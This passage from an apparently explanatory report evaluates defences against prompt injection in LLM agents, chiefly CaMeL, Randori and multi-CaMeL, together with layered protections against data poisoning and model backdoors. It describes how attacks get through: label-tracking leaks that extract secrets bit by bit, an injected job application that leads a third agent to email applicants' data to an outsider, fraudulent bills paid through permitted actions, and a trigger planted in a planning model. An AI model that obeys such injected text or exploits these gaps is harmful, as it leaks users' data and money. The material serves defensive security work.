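The policies blocked the few remaining attacks but also stopped CaMeL from completing almost half of the tasks it could complete without them. The exact rates are very uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks, but another research group found a similar loss on the Slack tasks, where CaMeL with policies completed 7 of 21.

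The policies may add more protection than the small number of attacks they stopped suggests. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool that the plan would not normally include, so fixing the plan in advance is usually enough. The policies matter mainly in the other 47, where the plan already contains a tool the attacker could misuse, and an adaptive attacker would concentrate on those. AgentDojo's attacks are also fairly simple, as its developers acknowledge, and were not designed to exploit the actions CaMeL permits.

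In two of the five successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file asked for, which removed the plan's protection and let the attacker choose the actions.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attack tests on each of five models, using a version of AgentDojo with several agents sharing the work. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it, even with no policies. The rate without CaMeL varied widely between models; it was 36.1% for GPT-4.1 but zero for the newer GPT-5.5. Because no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, these tests can't show whether CaMeL makes that model safer, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed against it.

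On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL without policies reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. The reduction was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so it may shrink as models get better at planning. All these results come from simulated tools, and real projects are likely to involve more situations that the plan doesn't cover.

### Gaps in the tracking

CaMeL's protection depends on correct labels, and Garby and colleagues found ways for information to lose its labels. Suppose a program changes a variable only if a secret bank balance is low. If the variable stays the same, anyone who sees it can infer that the balance is not low. CaMeL labels the variable as secret only when the change happens, so the unchanged variable reveals this information without a secret label. CaMeL also reruns a program after certain errors, but it does not track information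 through the code that does this. An attacker could use repeated runs to extract a secret one bit at a time.

Randori runs on an interpreter that avoids these flaws. Garby and colleagues produced a computer-checked proof that labelled data can't influence unlabelled results except through whether the program finishes. The guarantee doesn't cover explicit exceptions, which the planner may write into the program before the agent reads anything untrusted. Some tasks need these exceptions, and removing them lowered the completion rate with MiMo-v2.5 from 64.6% to 54.2%.

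Agents can also lose track of labels when they work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent read job applications from a database that contained an injected instruction. The coordinating agent put a summary of the results into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider, although none of the three agents had broken its own rules. The researchers' extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded against it in their tests, but it lowered performance on the professional tasks by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

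CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to write policies about a whole session, especially ones that require something to happen eventually. For example, a developer might want to require a test on known bad pages after any change to a data filter. A check on the edit alone can't enforce that, because the test comes later.

### What these designs cost

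Designs like CaMeL suit tasks that an agent can plan in advance. Debugging usually isn't one of them, because the next step depends on an error message and sensible instructions often come from outside, such as from a package's installation guide. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose long tasks require changes of plan and include helpful instructions from third parties. A design that ignores all outside instructions will fail at some of these tasks even without an attack. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Willison discusses a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that openly accepts this limitation. Its designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

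CaMeL also requires engineering work. An ordinary agent can work out a tool's output format by looking at the output, but CaMeL's planner has to write the program before seeing any output, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the output format to every tool. They consider this a modest, one-time job, which seems fair for a fixed set of tools but less so for a coding agent whose tools change every week.

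Brodt and colleagues compared the costs of many measures, including those below. The ratings are their judgement, not measurements.

| Measure | Loss of function | Effort to introduce | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection classifier | Low | Low | High |
| User confirmation | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Plan fixed in advance | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Separate models for instructions and data | High | High | Medium |
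| Least-privilege tool access | Medium | High | Medium |
| Sandbox | High | High | Low |

The table's rating of high loss of function for separate models fits the results for CaMeL, but some other ratings look optimistic. A classifier causes little trouble only if it has few false positives, and one that Google tested flagged at least 31% of harmless summaries of spam. User confirmation may need more upkeep than the table suggests, since Wiz found confirmation prompts that were misleading or appeared late in several products.

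The most important gap, which the table doesn't show, is that an attack can succeed using only actions the user has authorised. In both successful attacks on Randori, the user had asked the agent to read a bill and pay it. The attacker replaced the bill with a fraudulent one, and the agent paid it. Blocking the payment would also have blocked honest bills. The same problem arises when an agent adds a supplier's documents to a training set. Adding a poisoned document is the same permitted action as adding a good one, so a person or system still has to judge the content.

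### A pipeline with several layers

Imagine a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on examples from contractors and public websites, and uses a coding agent to maintain its data filters. It could combine detectors with the designs above like this:

| Layer | Failure it covers | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures, and hashes checked after delivery | Someone replaces a model, dataset or plugin after review | Anything malicious at the time of review |
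| Data filters and outlier detectors | The reviewed data already contained poison | Fluent poison unlike known attacks |
| Backdoor scan of the trained model | Poison got past the filters, or the downloaded model had a backdoor | Backdoors the scanner wasn't built to find |
| Separate planner and reader for the coding agent | An injected instruction gets past the input classifier | False content in a permitted action |
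| Sandbox and narrow permissions | The agent's plan is itself malicious | Harmful edits to files the agent may change |
| Human approval of filter changes, with a test on known bad pages | The agent makes a harmful edit within its permissions | Subtle changes that the reviewer and the test both miss |
| Provenance record | All the other layers fail | Harm that occurs before anyone notices |

A package's documentation might contain a hidden instruction to exempt one website from the filters. If the input classifier misses the instruction, the planner still never reads it. This separation may not hold if the task requires the agent to follow the documentation, but the agent can then only propose an edit inside the sandbox. The exemption should stand out to a reviewer who sees the actual change, and the test should fail if its known bad pages include some from that website. If the reviewer and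 the test both miss the exemption, the company can use the provenance record to find which models it trained after the edit.

A backdoor in the planning model is harder to deal with. Keeping untrusted content away from the planner blocks triggers on web pages, but not a trigger like the one Chaos Labs planted, which appears in an everyday user request. Such a trigger would make the plan malicious from the start. *CaMeLoT* notes that policies can still block some harmful tool calls. The sandbox also helps because its limits, like the policies, apply to any plan.

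The layers' miss rates can be multiplied together only if the layers fail independently. In that case, if three layers each miss 10% of attacks, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. If the company uses the same language model as input classifier, planner and reviewer of the agent's edits, one well-written text might fool it in all three roles, and the share of attacks that get through could be close to 10%. A hash check, a network restriction and a human reviewer have less in common, so an attacker would probably have to defeat each of them in a different way.
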